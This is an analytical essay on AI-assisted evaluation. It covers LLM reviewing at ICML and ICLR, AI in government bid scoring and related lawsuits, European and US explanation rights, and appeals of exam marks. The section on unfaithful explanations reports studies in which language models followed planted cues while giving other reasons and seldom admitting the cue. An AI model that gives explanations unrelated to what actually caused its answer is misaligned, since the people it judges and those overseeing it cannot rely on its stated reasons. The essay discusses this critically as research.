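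Reviewers seem to value choice. In the survey, 1,457 people answered a question about whether ICML should try adding fully automated, labelled reviews like those at AAAI-26. Of these, 31.7% wanted authors to be able to opt in, 22.2% wanted such reviews for every paper and 29.9% wanted none.

### Declared use at ICLR 2026

In 2026, ICLR gave authors no choice about AI use in reviews. Its rules allowed reviewers to use LLMs if they disclosed it, and held them responsible for what they submitted. Having an LLM write a review from scratch could breach the conference's ethics code if the review contained falsehoods or the reviewer had exposed a confidential paper.

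In November 2025, ICLR authors began complaining about reviews that seemed to be written entirely by an LLM. One had received 40 apparently AI-generated questions from a single reviewer. ICLR publishes its reviews, so outsiders could investigate. In *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated*, Emi (2025) ran all of them through Pangram's software, which classed 15,899 (21%) as fully AI-generated and detected some AI involvement in more than half.

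Emi works for the company that sells the software and took up the project after a researcher offered a bounty, so he had an interest in a striking result. He tested the program on ICLR reviews from 2022, and it classed none of them as fully AI-generated. That is good evidence that it rarely mistakes purely human writing for AI text. It is much weaker evidence that the program can distinguish a generated review from one that a person drafted and an LLM heavily rewrote, because such reviews barely existed in 2022. Emi also did not compare his results with reviewers' declarations, so the 21% includes any reviewers who followed the disclosure rule.

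He also found that reviews with more AI involvement gave higher scores, and concluded that reviewers were handing over their judgement to AI as well as their writing. That is plausible, as LLMs tend to be flattering. But reviewers who rely on AI might also read less carefully and avoid conflict, in which case they would have given generous scores anyway.

The programme chairs responded within days. ICLR announced that reviewers who posted very poor reviews containing false claims or invented references would face consequences, including the rejection of their own papers. Authors who had received such a review could send the area chairs a confidential message with evidence. This process did not help an author who believed an LLM had written a competent review of her paper but could not point to a factual error in it.

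The chairs then ran two AI-text detectors on every review and told area chairs which reviews both had flagged as entirely LLM-generated. According to ICLR's retrospective, area chairs could take this into account when judging a review's quality. Reviewers whom area chairs repeatedly flagged for low-quality work will lose their place in future. ICLR also reported there that it rejected papers for invented references and let their authors appeal in case of error. The retrospective mentions no paper that ICLR rejected because its author had submitted an AI-written review.

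A security breach makes it hard to tell whether any of this helped authors. On 27 November, ICLR learned that a flaw in the reviewing website had exposed the names of authors, reviewers and area chairs. To prevent collusion and harassment, ICLR (2025) restored all reviews and scores to their state before the discussion period and gave every paper a new area chair. The new chairs could read the earlier discussion, but if an author had persuaded a reviewer to raise a score, the increase was undone and the author had to hope that the new chair would reach the same conclusion.

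### Promises that are hard to check

ICML promised some authors that their reviewers would not use LLMs, and ICLR promised all authors that reviewers would disclose any use. Authors could not check either promise, because both concerned what reviewers did in private. *Both sides of LLM peer review at ICML 2026* describes a review its author received, which listed more than twenty numbered weaknesses, several of them factually wrong, and gave the lowest possible score. He was almost certain that an LLM had produced it but had no proof. He had used an LLM himself, under the permissive policy, to catch unfair comparisons in papers he was reviewing, and ICML rated him among its best reviewers. He now thinks that conferences should remove careless and hostile reviewers, whatever tools they use.

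Permitting some LLM use makes a conference's remaining rules harder to enforce. ICML's organisers recognised before the conference that once they let reviewers polish their text with LLMs, they could no longer use some detection tools, because these would flag reviewers who had followed the rules. They also admitted that they could not realistically enforce the requirement to use privacy-protecting tools. An author who allowed the permissive policy was therefore relying on reviewers' honesty for every limit within it. Under a complete ban, any proven LLM use is a breach, so the organisers at least have a clear rule to apply.

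Survey respondents who commented on future policy were mainly concerned about enforceability, but they drew opposite conclusions from it. Some favoured a complete ban even if people sometimes broke it, because any permitted use would gradually expand. Others thought that unenforceable limits punish only honest reviewers, and would rather allow broad use and judge the quality of each review. Judging quality is probably what protects authors from bad reviews, but it does less for authors who object to AI use itself, since a good review written by an LLM would pass.

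Conferences could also try to collect evidence while reviewers work. Survey respondents suggested an LLM that the conference hosts and monitors, as in the NeurIPS experiment. This would record how reviewers use the approved tool, but a reviewer could still open a different one. For its 2027 conference, ICLR's *Policy on LLM use for writing reviews or meta reviews* requires a reviewer who uses an LLM to write or edit any part of a review to also submit her own original assessment and her exchanges with the LLM. If the final review differs substantially from the original, the organisers will treat it as a misrepresentation.

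That rule gives organisers better evidence than a detector does, because they can see whether the reviewer's opinion existed before the LLM's text. But it depends on reviewers admitting that they used an LLM, and those who hide it will have nothing to hand in. Senior chairs may use the original assessment to check the review, but ICLR won't show it to authors.

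## Reasons and access to the record

Under ICLR's 2027 rule, authors will get reasons, in the form of the finished review, but no access to the record, which is the material behind the result, such as the text the system received, the score it gave and the evaluators' notes. An evaluator can also publish a general description of its system, which contains no information about individual submitters.

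### One rejected bid

Suppose the small cleaning firm loses the city council contract by four points out of 100. The firm got five out of ten for continuity of service, which was worth 20 points. The software had reported that the bid made no provision for staff absence. The firm had listed eight relief cleaners in a table, but the table disappeared when the council converted the file to plain text. An official read the software's comment and confirmed the mark. With an eight, the firm would have gained six points and won.

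An accurate general description might be that the software compares each answer with the published criteria and proposes a mark, which an official confirms. This would give the firm no sign that anything went wrong. A more candid description would add that the software can't read tables, but the firm would still have to guess that this had affected its own bid.

If the council explains that the firm lost marks for having no absence cover, the firm can spot the mistake because it knows what it wrote. It can't tell whether a person or the software made the mistake, but it can complain without knowing. To see that the mistake lost it the contract, it also needs the marks and their weights.

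The record would show the plain text without the table, the software's score of five and the official's approval a few seconds later. It might also show that the winner lost marks for the same reason. If so, correcting both bids could leave the result unchanged.

The reasons would not reveal some errors. If the software gives longer answers higher marks, the council might tell the firm that its account of quality control was "less developed" than the winner's, and the firm can't refute that comment. To expose the bias, somebody would have to compare the marks of all the bids with their length, or check whether the software gives a padded version of the same answer a higher mark.

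| What the firm gets | What it would learn | AI errors it could expose |
|---|---|---|
| General description | That software proposes marks and an official confirms them | Known weaknesses of the system, if the council admits them |
| Reasons for its result | That it lost marks for having no absence cover | Invented or overlooked facts about its own bid |
| Its own record | What the software read, what it proposed and what the official changed | Lost text, and marks that nobody really checked |
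| The record of every bid | How the software treated the others | Inconsistent marking, bias, and false credit given to the winner |

### How American bidders learn why they lost

US federal contracting gives losing bidders some reasons and some access to the record. The agency first publishes a solicitation stating what it wants to buy, the factors it will judge and their relative importance. Its evaluators must keep to those factors. In large competitions, a board of evaluators usually lists each proposal's strengths and weaknesses, and a senior official, the source selection authority, compares the proposals and chooses. That official may use the board's report but must exercise independent judgement.

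A losing firm can then ask for a debriefing. In a standard debriefing, the agency tells the firm about the significant weaknesses in its proposal, the overall ratings and prices of both the firm and the winner, and the main reasons for the choice. It must also give reasonable answers to questions about whether it followed the proper procedure, but it does not have to compare the proposals point by point.

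To see more, the firm generally has to file a protest, a formal challenge to the award. The agency then sends the Government Accountability Office (GAO) a report containing the relevant documents, and the protester has a short time to comment on it. Outside lawyers who accept a protective order can read the winner's proposal and the evaluators' findings but may not show them to their client. Some protests succeed, as when two firms won their challenge to a Defense Intelligence Agency competition in GAO's *Amentum Technology Inc.; SOS International LLC* (2026). A protester who wants a fuller record can go to the Court of Federal Claims. According to Crowell & Moring's *COFC* (2022), that court had become more willing to question the government's assurance that its record was complete.

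However, a firm has to decide within days whether to protest, based on the debriefing. It sees the documents that would show whether AI was involved only afterwards, if the agency kept them.

### Salient CRGT

The defence agency that handles background investigations received 11 bids to run its cloud computing systems, and chose Omni Fed's at $472 million over Salient CRGT's at $550 million. Salient protested, and the agency agreed to re-evaluate the two bids. It chose Omni again, rating it highly on all three technical factors and giving Salient low marks on two.

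In its second protest, Salient alleged, among many other complaints, that the agency had relied on AI instead of its own evaluators. GAO addressed this in a footnote in *Salient CRGT, Inc* (2026), decided on 5 January. The agency had attested that "human evaluators" assessed the bids. Salient did not respond to that point in its comments on the agency's report, so GAO treated the allegation as abandoned and dismissed it.

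*Should the Government Use AI Tools to Evaluate Contract Proposals?*, an article by Burr & Forman, a law firm that represents contractors, suggests that Salient dropped the argument because it lacked the information to support it. That is plausible, though GAO's decision does not explain Salient's silence. The assurance GAO quotes would be true even if the evaluators had worked from an AI summary, so it left Salient an obvious question to press.

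Salient may also have seen that the argument couldn't win. A protester must show competitive prejudice, meaning it would have had a substantial chance of getting the contract without the error. GAO found that even if the agency had given Salient the highest rating on both disputed factors, Salient's bid would only have matched Omni's on technical merit while costing about 15% more. The agency had already declined to pay more for another bid rated equal to Omni's. Proof that a chatbot had written Salient's entire evaluation might therefore not have changed the result.

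### The Trax lawsuit

Trax International had stronger grounds because it found an actual mistake in the Army's evaluation. It bid about $420 million to provide support services at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico. The Army chose Southwest Range Services, which already did the work, at about $449 million. The Army had marked Trax down for planning to reassign existing staff by mirroring the range's organisational structure. Trax pointed out that its proposal mentioned mirroring only once, in a different section.

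The Army conceded that this weakness was an error. According to GAO's *TRAX International Corporation* (2026), the error did not matter, because the official who chose the winner had relied on Southwest's strengths and had not mentioned the weakness when he explained his preference. GAO denied the protest on 14 May in a decision that does not mention AI.

In late July, Trax sued in the Court of Federal Claims and asked for a new evaluation. It now called the weakness "a classic AI hallucination" that no one on the evaluation board had checked, according to Washington Technology's August article *Contractor alleges Army inappropriately used AI to make $450M contract award*. The Army stated that the deciding official had not used AI, but Trax says the Army "refused to say" whether the board had, according to Federal News Network's *Lawsuit over Army’s use of AI in contract award could increase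 transparency*. Trax considers it critical whether the board used AI because, it says, the official simply adopted the board's findings. No ruling had been reported by early December 2026.

The invented weakness is weak evidence of AI use on its own. A tired evaluator reading three long proposals can also attribute one firm's plan to another, or remember a word and forget its context. Trax didn't need to know the cause to get the Army to admit the mistake, because the reasons were enough.

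The cause matters more for the findings that Trax could not check from its own proposal. If a model invented one weakness, it may also have invented some of Southwest's strengths, and the award rested on those strengths. But GAO compared several of the disputed strengths with Southwest's proposal and found support for them, which makes them reasonable whether a person or a model identified them. For instance, Southwest had promised to keep all the existing staff, and its organisation chart had fewer layers of management than Trax's.

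However, that comparison can't reveal what a system left out. Southwest received six strengths of various kinds for management and staffing, and Trax received three. If a model read both proposals and overlooked some of Trax's good points, the comparison of the two companies could be unfair even if every listed strength was real. Trax's lawyers could look for such omissions by reading the two proposals side by side, but they would have a much stronger case if the record showed that nobody on the board had done so.

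Ira Rushing, a lawyer quoted by Federal News Network, expects that if the suit survives a motion to dismiss, the most interesting news will come from discovery, when a court can order a party to hand over evidence. The Court of Federal Claims normally decides bid cases on the agency's record and allows little discovery, so Trax may first have to show that the record is incomplete.

### Evidence that nobody keeps

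Some agencies now announce in the solicitation that they use AI. Burr & Forman describe a solicitation from US Special Operations Command, which warns that it may use AI to summarise proposals, check their compliance and highlight possible strengths, weaknesses and risks. The command promises that government staff will make all the final judgements, and describes the AI tool as "an output-only system" whose report data is not saved.

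A bidder there gets clear notice and a general description, and can ask for a debriefing. But if the tool reports a weakness that doesn't exist and an evaluator copies it into her notes, her notes will hold the only copy. The protester's lawyers could see that the finding was wrong but not where it came from, and they couldn't check whether the tool had made similar mistakes about other bids.

No federal acquisition rule specifically covers AI in bid evaluation, though the ordinary requirements of fairness and documentation still apply. OMB, the White House budget office, requires agencies to adopt minimum risk practices for "high-impact" AI. Timm (2026), in *Disclosure for thee but not for me*, argues that evaluation tools belong in that category, so agencies should test them, train their staff and manage the harms. Timm, who litigates bid protests, wrote in July that no protest about AI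 evaluation had reached a decision on the merits. He told reporters that few civilian agencies classify such tools as high-impact, which he expects will make it harder for contractors to prove misuse.

National Law Review's *Shadow AI in Government Contract Proposal Evaluations* (2026) advises contractors to search debriefing material for traces of AI use, such as repetitive or generic wording, references to things not in the proposal, and sudden changes of style. Evaluators produced all of these before LLMs existed, so these signs justify a question but prove very little. The article's better advice is to ask at the debriefing how the evaluators prepared their narratives. An agency that answers falsely takes a real risk if the firm later protests.

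### Procurement rules in Italy and Britain

Italian law gives bidders a direct right to know. This right grew out of disputes over an algorithm that assigned schoolteachers to posts, some of them far from home, without an explanation they could follow. In 2019, the Council of State, Italy's highest administrative court, allowed public bodies to use such software if people can find out how it works, including who designed it, what data it uses and how it ranks priorities. The court also required safeguards against discrimination and ruled that the software must not be the sole basis of a decision.

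Article 30 of Italy's 2023 public contracts code applies the same conditions to procurement. A firm has the right to know about any automated process that concerns it and to receive meaningful information about its logic. A person must be able to check, confirm or reject the automated decision. Contracting authorities must secure access to the source code and documentation when they buy such tools, and publish a list of the ones they use. These rules protect companies, which Article 22 of the GDPR does not cover.

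Under Article 30, the cleaning firm would learn that the council used software and roughly how. It is less clear whether "meaningful information" includes the converted text with the missing table. The firm would probably have to rely on Italy's general rules on access to administrative documents, which give losing bidders access to much of the file.

British guidance on AI in procurement, which the Cabinet Office first issued in 2024, concentrates on bidders' use of AI and suggests questions that buyers can ask about whether AI helped to write a tender. Bidders get reasons under the Procurement Act 2023 instead. For contracts that the act covers, the buyer must normally send each assessed bidder a summary with its scores against the award criteria, an explanation of them, and the corresponding information about the winner. The buyer must then wait at least eight working days before signing.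 The cleaning firm would learn about the supposed lack of absence cover in time to object, even if the council never mentioned the software. To see the software's output, it would probably have to ask the council or go to court.

### The American law on background reports

Job applicants rarely get anything like a debriefing. In the United States, though, an old law about credit files gives some of them an unusual right, which is to see the evidence before the employer rejects them. The Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 covers "consumer reports", which include background checks that an outside company sells to employers. The process has six steps:

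1. The employer tells the applicant in writing, in a document that contains nothing else, that it may obtain a report.
2. The applicant authorises this in writing.
3. The employer certifies to the reporting company that it has done both and will follow the remaining rules.
4. If the employer intends to reject the applicant even partly because of the report, it first gives her a copy and a summary of her rights.
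5. After rejecting her, it tells her which company supplied the report, that this company did not make the decision, and that she can get a free copy and dispute mistakes.
6. If she disputes something, the company must investigate free of charge, usually within 30 days, and correct or delete whatever is wrong or can't be verified.

The fourth step is the most valuable because it lets her tell the employer about a mistake while the job is still open, for example if the report confuses her with a convicted burglar of the same name. The words "even partly" also matter, because the employer can't avoid these duties by having a recruiter make the final decision, as it often can under Article 22.

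Two jobseekers filed *Kistler v. Eightfold AI* in California in January 2026, arguing that this law covers AI candidate scores. They allege that Eightfold, whose software many large employers use, gathers information about applicants from outside sources and rates their likelihood of success from zero to five, without giving them a copy or a chance to correct it. Eightfold has denied scraping social media and says its platform uses data that candidates choose to share or that its customers provide.

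The claim depends on how a court classifies the company. The act applies to businesses that regularly assemble or evaluate information about people to supply reports to others. If Eightfold builds profiles from its own sources and sells the ratings, it looks much like a background-check firm. If it only supplies software that an employer uses to analyse its own applications, it looks more like the maker of a spreadsheet. A federal appeals court took the second view of a different product in *Zabriskie v. Fannie Mae* (2019), holding that the mortgage company Fannie Mae did not become a reporting agency by licensing underwriting software to lenders. The plaintiffs' allegations about outside data are therefore central, because they distinguish Eightfold from that case.

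The federal consumer protection bureau supported a broad reading in 2024, when it advised that the act could cover algorithmic scores used in hiring. It withdrew that guidance in 2025. The withdrawal doesn't change the statute, but it means the argument will be made mainly in private lawsuits.

A win would help some applicants more than others. Someone whose profile listed the wrong degree could have it corrected, but someone with an accurate profile and a score of 2.1 would have trouble disputing the score, because a prediction of success isn't false in the way a wrong date of birth is. She could challenge the facts behind the score, but the act was not designed to make a company justify how it weighted them. An employer that built the same system in-house would normally fall outside the act altogether, although its applicants would know just as little about how they were judged.

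### Explanations under European law

Article 15 of the GDPR lets people ask for a copy of their personal data and, where an organisation makes automated decisions about them, for "meaningful information about the logic involved". The EU's Court of Justice interpreted that phrase in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* in February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit firm Dun & Bradstreet had rated her too risky. She asked how the firm had reached that rating, and it resisted, citing trade secrecy.

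The Court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data to produce the result. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step would be enough, because she couldn't understand either. The Court suggested that the firm could tell her how far different personal data would have led to a different result. A useful answer might be that she would have passed with two more years at her current address.

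An explanation of that kind comes close to giving reasons, and it can expose an error. If she has lived at the address for ten years, she knows the firm's data is wrong. But it gives her only one path to a better result, and there may be many others that the firm chooses not to mention. An employer could truthfully tell a rejected applicant that another year's experience would have changed the result, without mentioning that a different surname would have changed it too.

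The right to information about the logic applies only to automated decision-making, so an evaluator can dispute it by arguing that a human made the decision. The right to a copy of one's data applies either way. In *Nowak* (2017), the Court held that a candidate's exam answers and the examiner's comments on them are his personal data. An AI system's comments on a script would very probably count as well. British law exempts candidates' answers from data access requests but not the marker's comments, so a student in England could in principle ask her exam board for whatever an AI marker had recorded about her script.

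The EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation that applies even when a person took part in the decision. Under Article 86, if an organisation uses a listed high-risk system, such as hiring or exam-marking software, in a decision that significantly and adversely affects someone, that person can ask the organisation to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Software that scores bids is not on the list. Article 86 is in a different chapter from the rules that the EU has postponed to December 2027, but it relies on the same classification of high-risk systems, so people may struggle to use it before then.

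Article 86 would help an applicant rejected by a recruiter who had seen an AI score. The recruiter's employer would have to explain what role the score played in the decision, which the GDPR may not require. Article 86 wouldn't require the employer to hand over the score itself, so the applicant would be wise to make a data access request at the same time.

### Secret scores in Houston

In 2017, American teachers tested in court whether a public employer may rely on scores that nobody outside the supplier can check. Houston's school district rated teachers partly with EVAAS, a statistical system from the software company SAS. It estimated how much each teacher had added to pupils' test results by comparing those results with what the pupils were expected to get. The district used low ratings as grounds for ending contracts. SAS treated the method as a trade secret, and the teachers' own expert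 could not reproduce the scores.

In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District*, a federal judge rejected the teachers' broader claim that using such scores was irrational, but let their procedural claim go to trial. He observed that a score could be wrong for many reasons, from mistyped data to faulty code, and that the teachers had no meaningful way to find out without access to the data and method. The district couldn't easily correct a score either, because each one depended on other teachers' results and it might have to recalculate them all.

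The district had explained the system in general terms and had given teachers their scores. It had also, in effect, given each teacher a reason by telling her that her pupils had made less progress than expected. None of this let her check the arithmetic. The case therefore strongly supports access to the record when the judgement is a calculation. It was settled before trial, and the district agreed not to use such scores to dismiss teachers while the teachers could not independently verify them.

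The teachers, like Eldridge with his disability benefits, were trying to stop the government from taking something they already had, so the ruling gives no right to an author whose paper a conference rejects.

### Trade secrets

Suppliers have a legitimate interest in keeping their methods from competitors, and few would sell evaluation software if every rejected applicant could publish the code. But the cleaning firm needs only the text that the software read, the mark and the comment, which are mostly about its own bid.

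When a submitter does need protected material, the legal systems described above handle it in several ways. GAO lets the protester's lawyers see documents that the protester can't. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the Court required a firm that pleads secrecy to give the disputed information to the regulator or a court, which must weigh the competing interests. It also held that national law may not rule out access in advance. Italy's Council of State took the firmest view, reasoning that companies that supply software for the exercise of public power accept the transparency that goes with it. The Houston judge left the secret protected but questioned whether the district could use it to dismiss people.

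The Houston approach seems fairest when the stakes are high. It doesn't force a supplier to reveal anything, but it makes the evaluator bear the consequences of secrecy, and the evaluator, unlike the submitter, can choose a different supplier. A buyer could also prevent most disputes by requiring, in its contract with the supplier, the right to show each bidder the system's output on their bid.

### Gaming

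Evaluators also worry that submitters will use what they learn to get better marks without doing better work. If the cleaning firm learns that the software looks for the phrase "relief staff", it will use the phrase next time, and so will firms that have no relief staff. Access to the records of many bids would make this easier, since a consultant could collect the comments and work out what the software rewards.

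People already tailor submissions to human judges. Firms hire former officials to write bids, and students learn which words earn marks. Disclosing the real criteria mostly improves submissions, because a firm that learns absence cover matters may arrange some. Disclosure does harm when the software rewards a feature that merely tends to accompany quality, such as length, because a firm can then add the feature without the quality. That is a reason to keep such details secret in the short run, but it's a better reason not to use the software, because firms will eventually discover the feature and the honest ones will be the last to exploit it.

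Releasing the record after the award removes part of the conflict, because a bidder can no longer change the losing bid. An evaluator can also withhold the exact instructions it gave the model for as long as it is using them, but release the model's output on each submission straight away. The rejected firm loses little, since the output on its own bid would reveal most errors about that bid.

### Explanations that don't match the cause

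An LLM can write a fluent justification for any mark it gives, and the justification may have little to do with how it arrived at the mark. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin and colleagues added misleading cues to multiple-choice questions. They either made option A the right answer in every worked example or suggested a wrong answer in the prompt. The models tended to follow the cues, and accuracy on a set of reasoning tasks fell by as much as 36 percentage points when the prompt suggested an answer. The models' explanations gave other reasons and almost never mentioned the cue.

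Models that write out their reasoning before answering don't reliably reveal what caused their answers. Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) planted hints in questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1 39%. A sensible-looking explanation is therefore poor evidence of the real cause. Much stronger models have since replaced both, and these experiments don't show how often the newer ones acknowledge hints.

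People also invent reasons. A recruiter who dislikes an accent may sincerely write that the candidate "lacked energy". American procurement law has long dealt with this by giving more weight to what evaluators wrote at the time than to explanations an agency produces after a protest. The same principle is useful for AI, because a model asked a month later why the cleaning firm got five will write a new explanation based on whatever the council gives it then. The comment the official saw on the day is more reliable evidence of what influenced her, even if it misstates what influenced the model.

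Stated reasons can still be useful when they don't reflect how the software reached its result, because people can check them against what they submitted. If the council says the bid had no absence cover, the firm can check the bid. Unfaithful explanations do the most damage when the stated reason is true but didn't cause the result. A firm with slightly thin quality control can't contest a remark about it, even though the software may have marked the bid down for its length or the firm's foreign name.

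Investigators can expose this by changing the suspected feature and running the system again. For example, they could give the software the same bid under a different company name and see whether the average mark changes. They would need to repeat the test several times because LLM marks can vary from run to run. They can do this only if the council kept the text the software received, the software's instructions and settings, and the version of the model. Suppliers update and retire models often, so a council should either arrange continued access to the old version or run the tests while it is still available. If an agency's tool deletes its reports, the agency can't even establish which mark the tests should reproduce.

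## Appeals and human re-evaluation

A submitter who finds a mistake in her result still needs someone with the power to correct it. Suppose Maya, 16, gets a 3 in GCSE English language but needs a 4 for her chosen college course. An appeal can help her only if several parts of the process work.

A student appealing her grade needs standing, meaning that she can file the appeal herself or make somebody file it for her. She needs grounds that fit her complaint, because a board that corrects only addition errors can't help someone whose examiner misunderstood her essay. The appeal can't be too expensive or carry too great a risk of a lower grade. The deadline has to leave her time to see her marked script and get advice. The reviewer has to be competent to mark her work and able to judge it without being swayed by the first mark. The correction also has to arrive in time, since a grade 4 in November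 won't get her into a college that filled its places in September.

An appeal can fail because one part of the process is missing. At AAAI-26, authors whose papers were rejected in the first phase had no chance to respond to the AI review beforehand, and a firm that loses a bid for a U.S. federal contract has only days to decide whether to protest.

### How England reviews a mark

Exam marking is the best place to study appeals because they are routine there and the regulator counts them. The exam boards' membership body, the Joint Council for Qualifications (JCQ), publishes common rules for England's boards. According to JCQ's *Post results* and Ofqual's *What to do if you think there is a mistake* (2026), a challenge to Maya's mark would go like this:

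1. Before results day, her school explains the arrangements in writing. Afterwards, it can get her marked script from the board.
2. Maya consents in writing, once the school has told her that her mark and grade can fall as well as rise.
3. The school sends the request. Boards don't accept requests from pupils or parents, although private candidates can apply directly. If the school refuses to ask, it must let Maya appeal against its refusal.
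4. The board checks that the examiner marked every part and added up correctly. A trained reviewer then looks for errors in the marking.
5. The board corrects any errors and gives a reason for its decision. It may charge a fee if the grade stays the same.
6. If the school still disagrees, it can appeal. A senior member of the board's staff with no earlier part in the case decides first, and the school can then go to a panel of at least three people, one of them independent of the board.
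7. Finally, the school can ask Ofqual to check, free of charge, whether the board followed the proper procedure. Ofqual won't look at the script, but it can ask the board to think again.

The reviewer in the fourth step may change a mark only for an administrative error, a wrong mark on a question with a single right answer, or an "unreasonable exercise of academic judgement". If the examiner gave Maya's essay 18 out of 40 and the reviewer would have given it 21, the 18 stands as long as a reasonable examiner could have chosen it. England's well-developed appeals process therefore does not include human re-evaluation in the sense of a fresh assessment.

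The best argument for changing a mark only if it was unreasonable is that marks for the same essay vary. If every request produced a new mark, pupils who asked would get a second chance at a higher one and the others wouldn't. But a reviewer must see the original mark to judge whether it was reasonable, so this rule necessarily lets that mark influence the reviewer's judgment.

The timing of exam reviews works much better. A level results came out on 13 August 2026, and schools had a week to request priority reviews. The boards aimed to finish these by 3 September, and the university admissions service advises universities to hold places open until then. Only Pearson offers a priority service for GCSEs, but ordinary GCSE reviews took 6.3 days on average in 2025. Maya's weakest point is her standing to request a review, because she depends on a school that may have to pay if the request is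 unsuccessful.

### How often a review changes a grade

Ofqual's *Reviews of marking and moderation for GCSE, AS and A level* (2025) covers reviews after the summer 2025 exams. The last two rows of the table below come from Ofqual's *Appeals for GCSE, AS, A level and Project qualifications* (2026). They cover the whole academic year, in which the boards issued slightly more results than in the summer alone.

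| Stage | Grades | Share of all grades |
|---|---|---|
| Awarded | 6,526,780 | 100% |
| Challenged through a review | 301,980 | 4.6% |
| Changed after a review | 72,875 | 1.1% |
| Challenged through an appeal | 2,170 | 0.03% |
| Changed after an appeal | 720 | 0.01% |

Boards changed about a quarter of the challenged grades, nearly always upwards. At GCSE, 58,500 grades rose and only 230 fell, although reviewers lowered the mark in 11% of the components they reviewed. Schools probably challenge grades that are just below a boundary, where losing a mark or two would not change the grade. A quarter of the challenged GCSE grades were 3s, one short of the 4 that pupils often need for further study. The warning that Maya's grade could go down is accurate, but it would frighten her much less if the school also gave her these figures.

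Few schools appeal after a review, but boards upheld 56.6% of the 1,930 appeals they received. That suggests reviewers miss some errors, although schools may appeal only their strongest cases, and the total includes disputes about cheating penalties and adjustments for disabled students.

Sherwood (2025), in *What Ofqual’s new exam data reveals about grading errors*, calculated that 38.8% of reviews of marking led to a corrected mark, while 97.1% of marks never had a review. If the unreviewed marks were wrong at the same rate, 6.8 million of the 17.5 million marks would be wrong.

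That calculation would be a mistake, because the reviewed marks are not a random sample. Ofqual's *Background information for reviews of marking and moderation* (2025) explains that since 2022, boards have had to let schools see marked GCSE scripts before the deadline for requesting a review. Schools can choose the scripts where the marking looks wrong, and the fee discourages hopeless requests.

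The share of marks changed on review also depends on why schools ask. On one AQA economics paper, reviewers changed the mark in 76% of 235 cases. On AQA's first GCSE English language paper, schools requested 42,700 reviews and reviewers changed only 17% of the marks. The gap probably arises because schools request English reviews in hope, as the grade matters so much, and because reviewers rarely find an essay mark unreasonable. English examiners are unlikely to be four times as accurate as economics examiners, since essays are harder to mark consistently.

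Some of the unreviewed marks may also be wrong. The known corrections amount to 1.1% of all marks, so the true error rate is at least about that. If one in twenty of the unreviewed marks were wrong, the overall rate would be about 6%. Many of these errors would be small, since more than two-fifths of the corrections at GCSE were by a single mark. To estimate the true rate, a board would have to review a random sample of marks.

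### When the first marker is a machine

Ofqual doesn't let AI be the sole marker, so appeals against a purely AI mark remain hypothetical in England. Its chief regulator, Sir Ian Bauckham, told MPs in January 2026 why such appeals would be difficult (House of Commons Education Committee, *The Work of the Office of Qualifications and Examinations Regulation*, 2026). He thinks students should be able to have a different human being look at their work. But if that person decided the AI had got a mark wrong, he said, this would raise a question about everyone else the system had marked: "Are they all wrong, even if they have not asked for a review?"

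Unlike one examiner, a model can repeat a mistake in every script with the same kind of answer. Nearly 600,000 students took that AQA English language paper. If one successful appeal forced the board to re-mark all their scripts at ten minutes each, examiners would need about 100,000 hours while universities and colleges waited for results.

Williamson considered a narrower remedy in the working paper that Ofqual published the day after the hearing. If the board could explain the mistake, it could re-mark only the affected scripts. But unless the question had a single right answer, those scripts would then have been marked against slightly different criteria from the rest.

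Bauckham's question therefore has a reasonable answer when people can describe the mistake. If a model rejected a correct spelling of a chemical, the board could search every typed answer for that spelling, which would be much more difficult to do for the slips of thousands of examiners. The question is much harder to answer if the model undervalued an essay for no reason anyone can identify, because the board can't tell which other essays have the same problem. It could then have people re-mark a random sample, and re-mark more if they found many similar mistakes.

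Williamson judged in January that the evidence didn't support a general case for AI marking in high-stakes exams, but she thought specific exams might produce that evidence in future. A board that wanted to use AI this way would also have to decide what a human second mark is for. England's present grounds for review don't suit AI marking well. If, as Williamson thinks, no current AI system exercises academic judgement, a reviewer could hardly find that one had exercised it unreasonably. The reviewer could instead ask whether a reasonable examiner might have given the same mark, but would still start from the AI's mark. Williamson notes that people may be worse at checking work than at doing it, particularly when most of what they check is correct.

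A fresh mark from someone who hasn't seen the machine's mark would be a true human re-evaluation. But only students who asked for one would have a person's judgement replace the machine's. If asking could raise a mark but never lower it, every well-advised student would ask.

The human examiner could also be less accurate than the AI. Suppose the AI gives 5% of students the wrong grade and human examiners give 10% the wrong grade. If students appealed at random and the human grade always replaced the AI's, the error rate among them would rise from 5% to 10%. If students appealed selectively and 30% of the challenged grades were wrong, the error rate would instead fall to about 10%, assuming the examiners' mistakes were unrelated to the AI's. Appeals against a good AI marker therefore help only if students can tell when it has made a mistake, which requires access to the marked script and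 the comments.

Running the model again would not be an appeal. Some systems always give the same script the same mark, so a second run would change nothing. An LLM might give a different mark, but that would show only that the first depended partly on chance, not that the second was better.

Bauckham (2026), writing for teachers in *Ofqual boss*, argued that even a technically perfect marking system fails if people don't understand how it works or who is responsible when something goes wrong. Making clear who is responsible is easier than explaining how the system works, since an exam board could name a senior examiner who answers for the AI's marks and can overrule them.

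### How three failures came to light

In 2020 the government cancelled England's summer exams because of the pandemic. Teachers submitted a grade for each student and ranked the students in each subject. Ofqual's algorithm, a statistical formula much simpler than an LLM, then calculated how many of each grade a school should get, based mainly on the school's past results and its students' earlier attainment. It gave out those grades in the order of the teachers' ranking. For small classes it relied wholly or partly on the teachers' grades, which were usually more generous. This tended to favour private schools. When A level results came out on 13 August, about 39% of grades were lower than the ones teachers had submitted.

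Nobody had to investigate to discover this, because schools knew what they had submitted and hundreds of thousands of students got their results on the same morning. Individual appeals were of little use. A school could complain about wrong data or argue that its past results were a poor guide, but a student could not dispute her place in the ranking and had no exam script for anyone to re-mark. On 15 August Ofqual published rules that would have let some students appeal using mock exam results, then withdrew them within hours. Two days later it gave every student the teacher's grade if that was higher. Students got this remedy through protest, and for some it came after universities had filled their courses.

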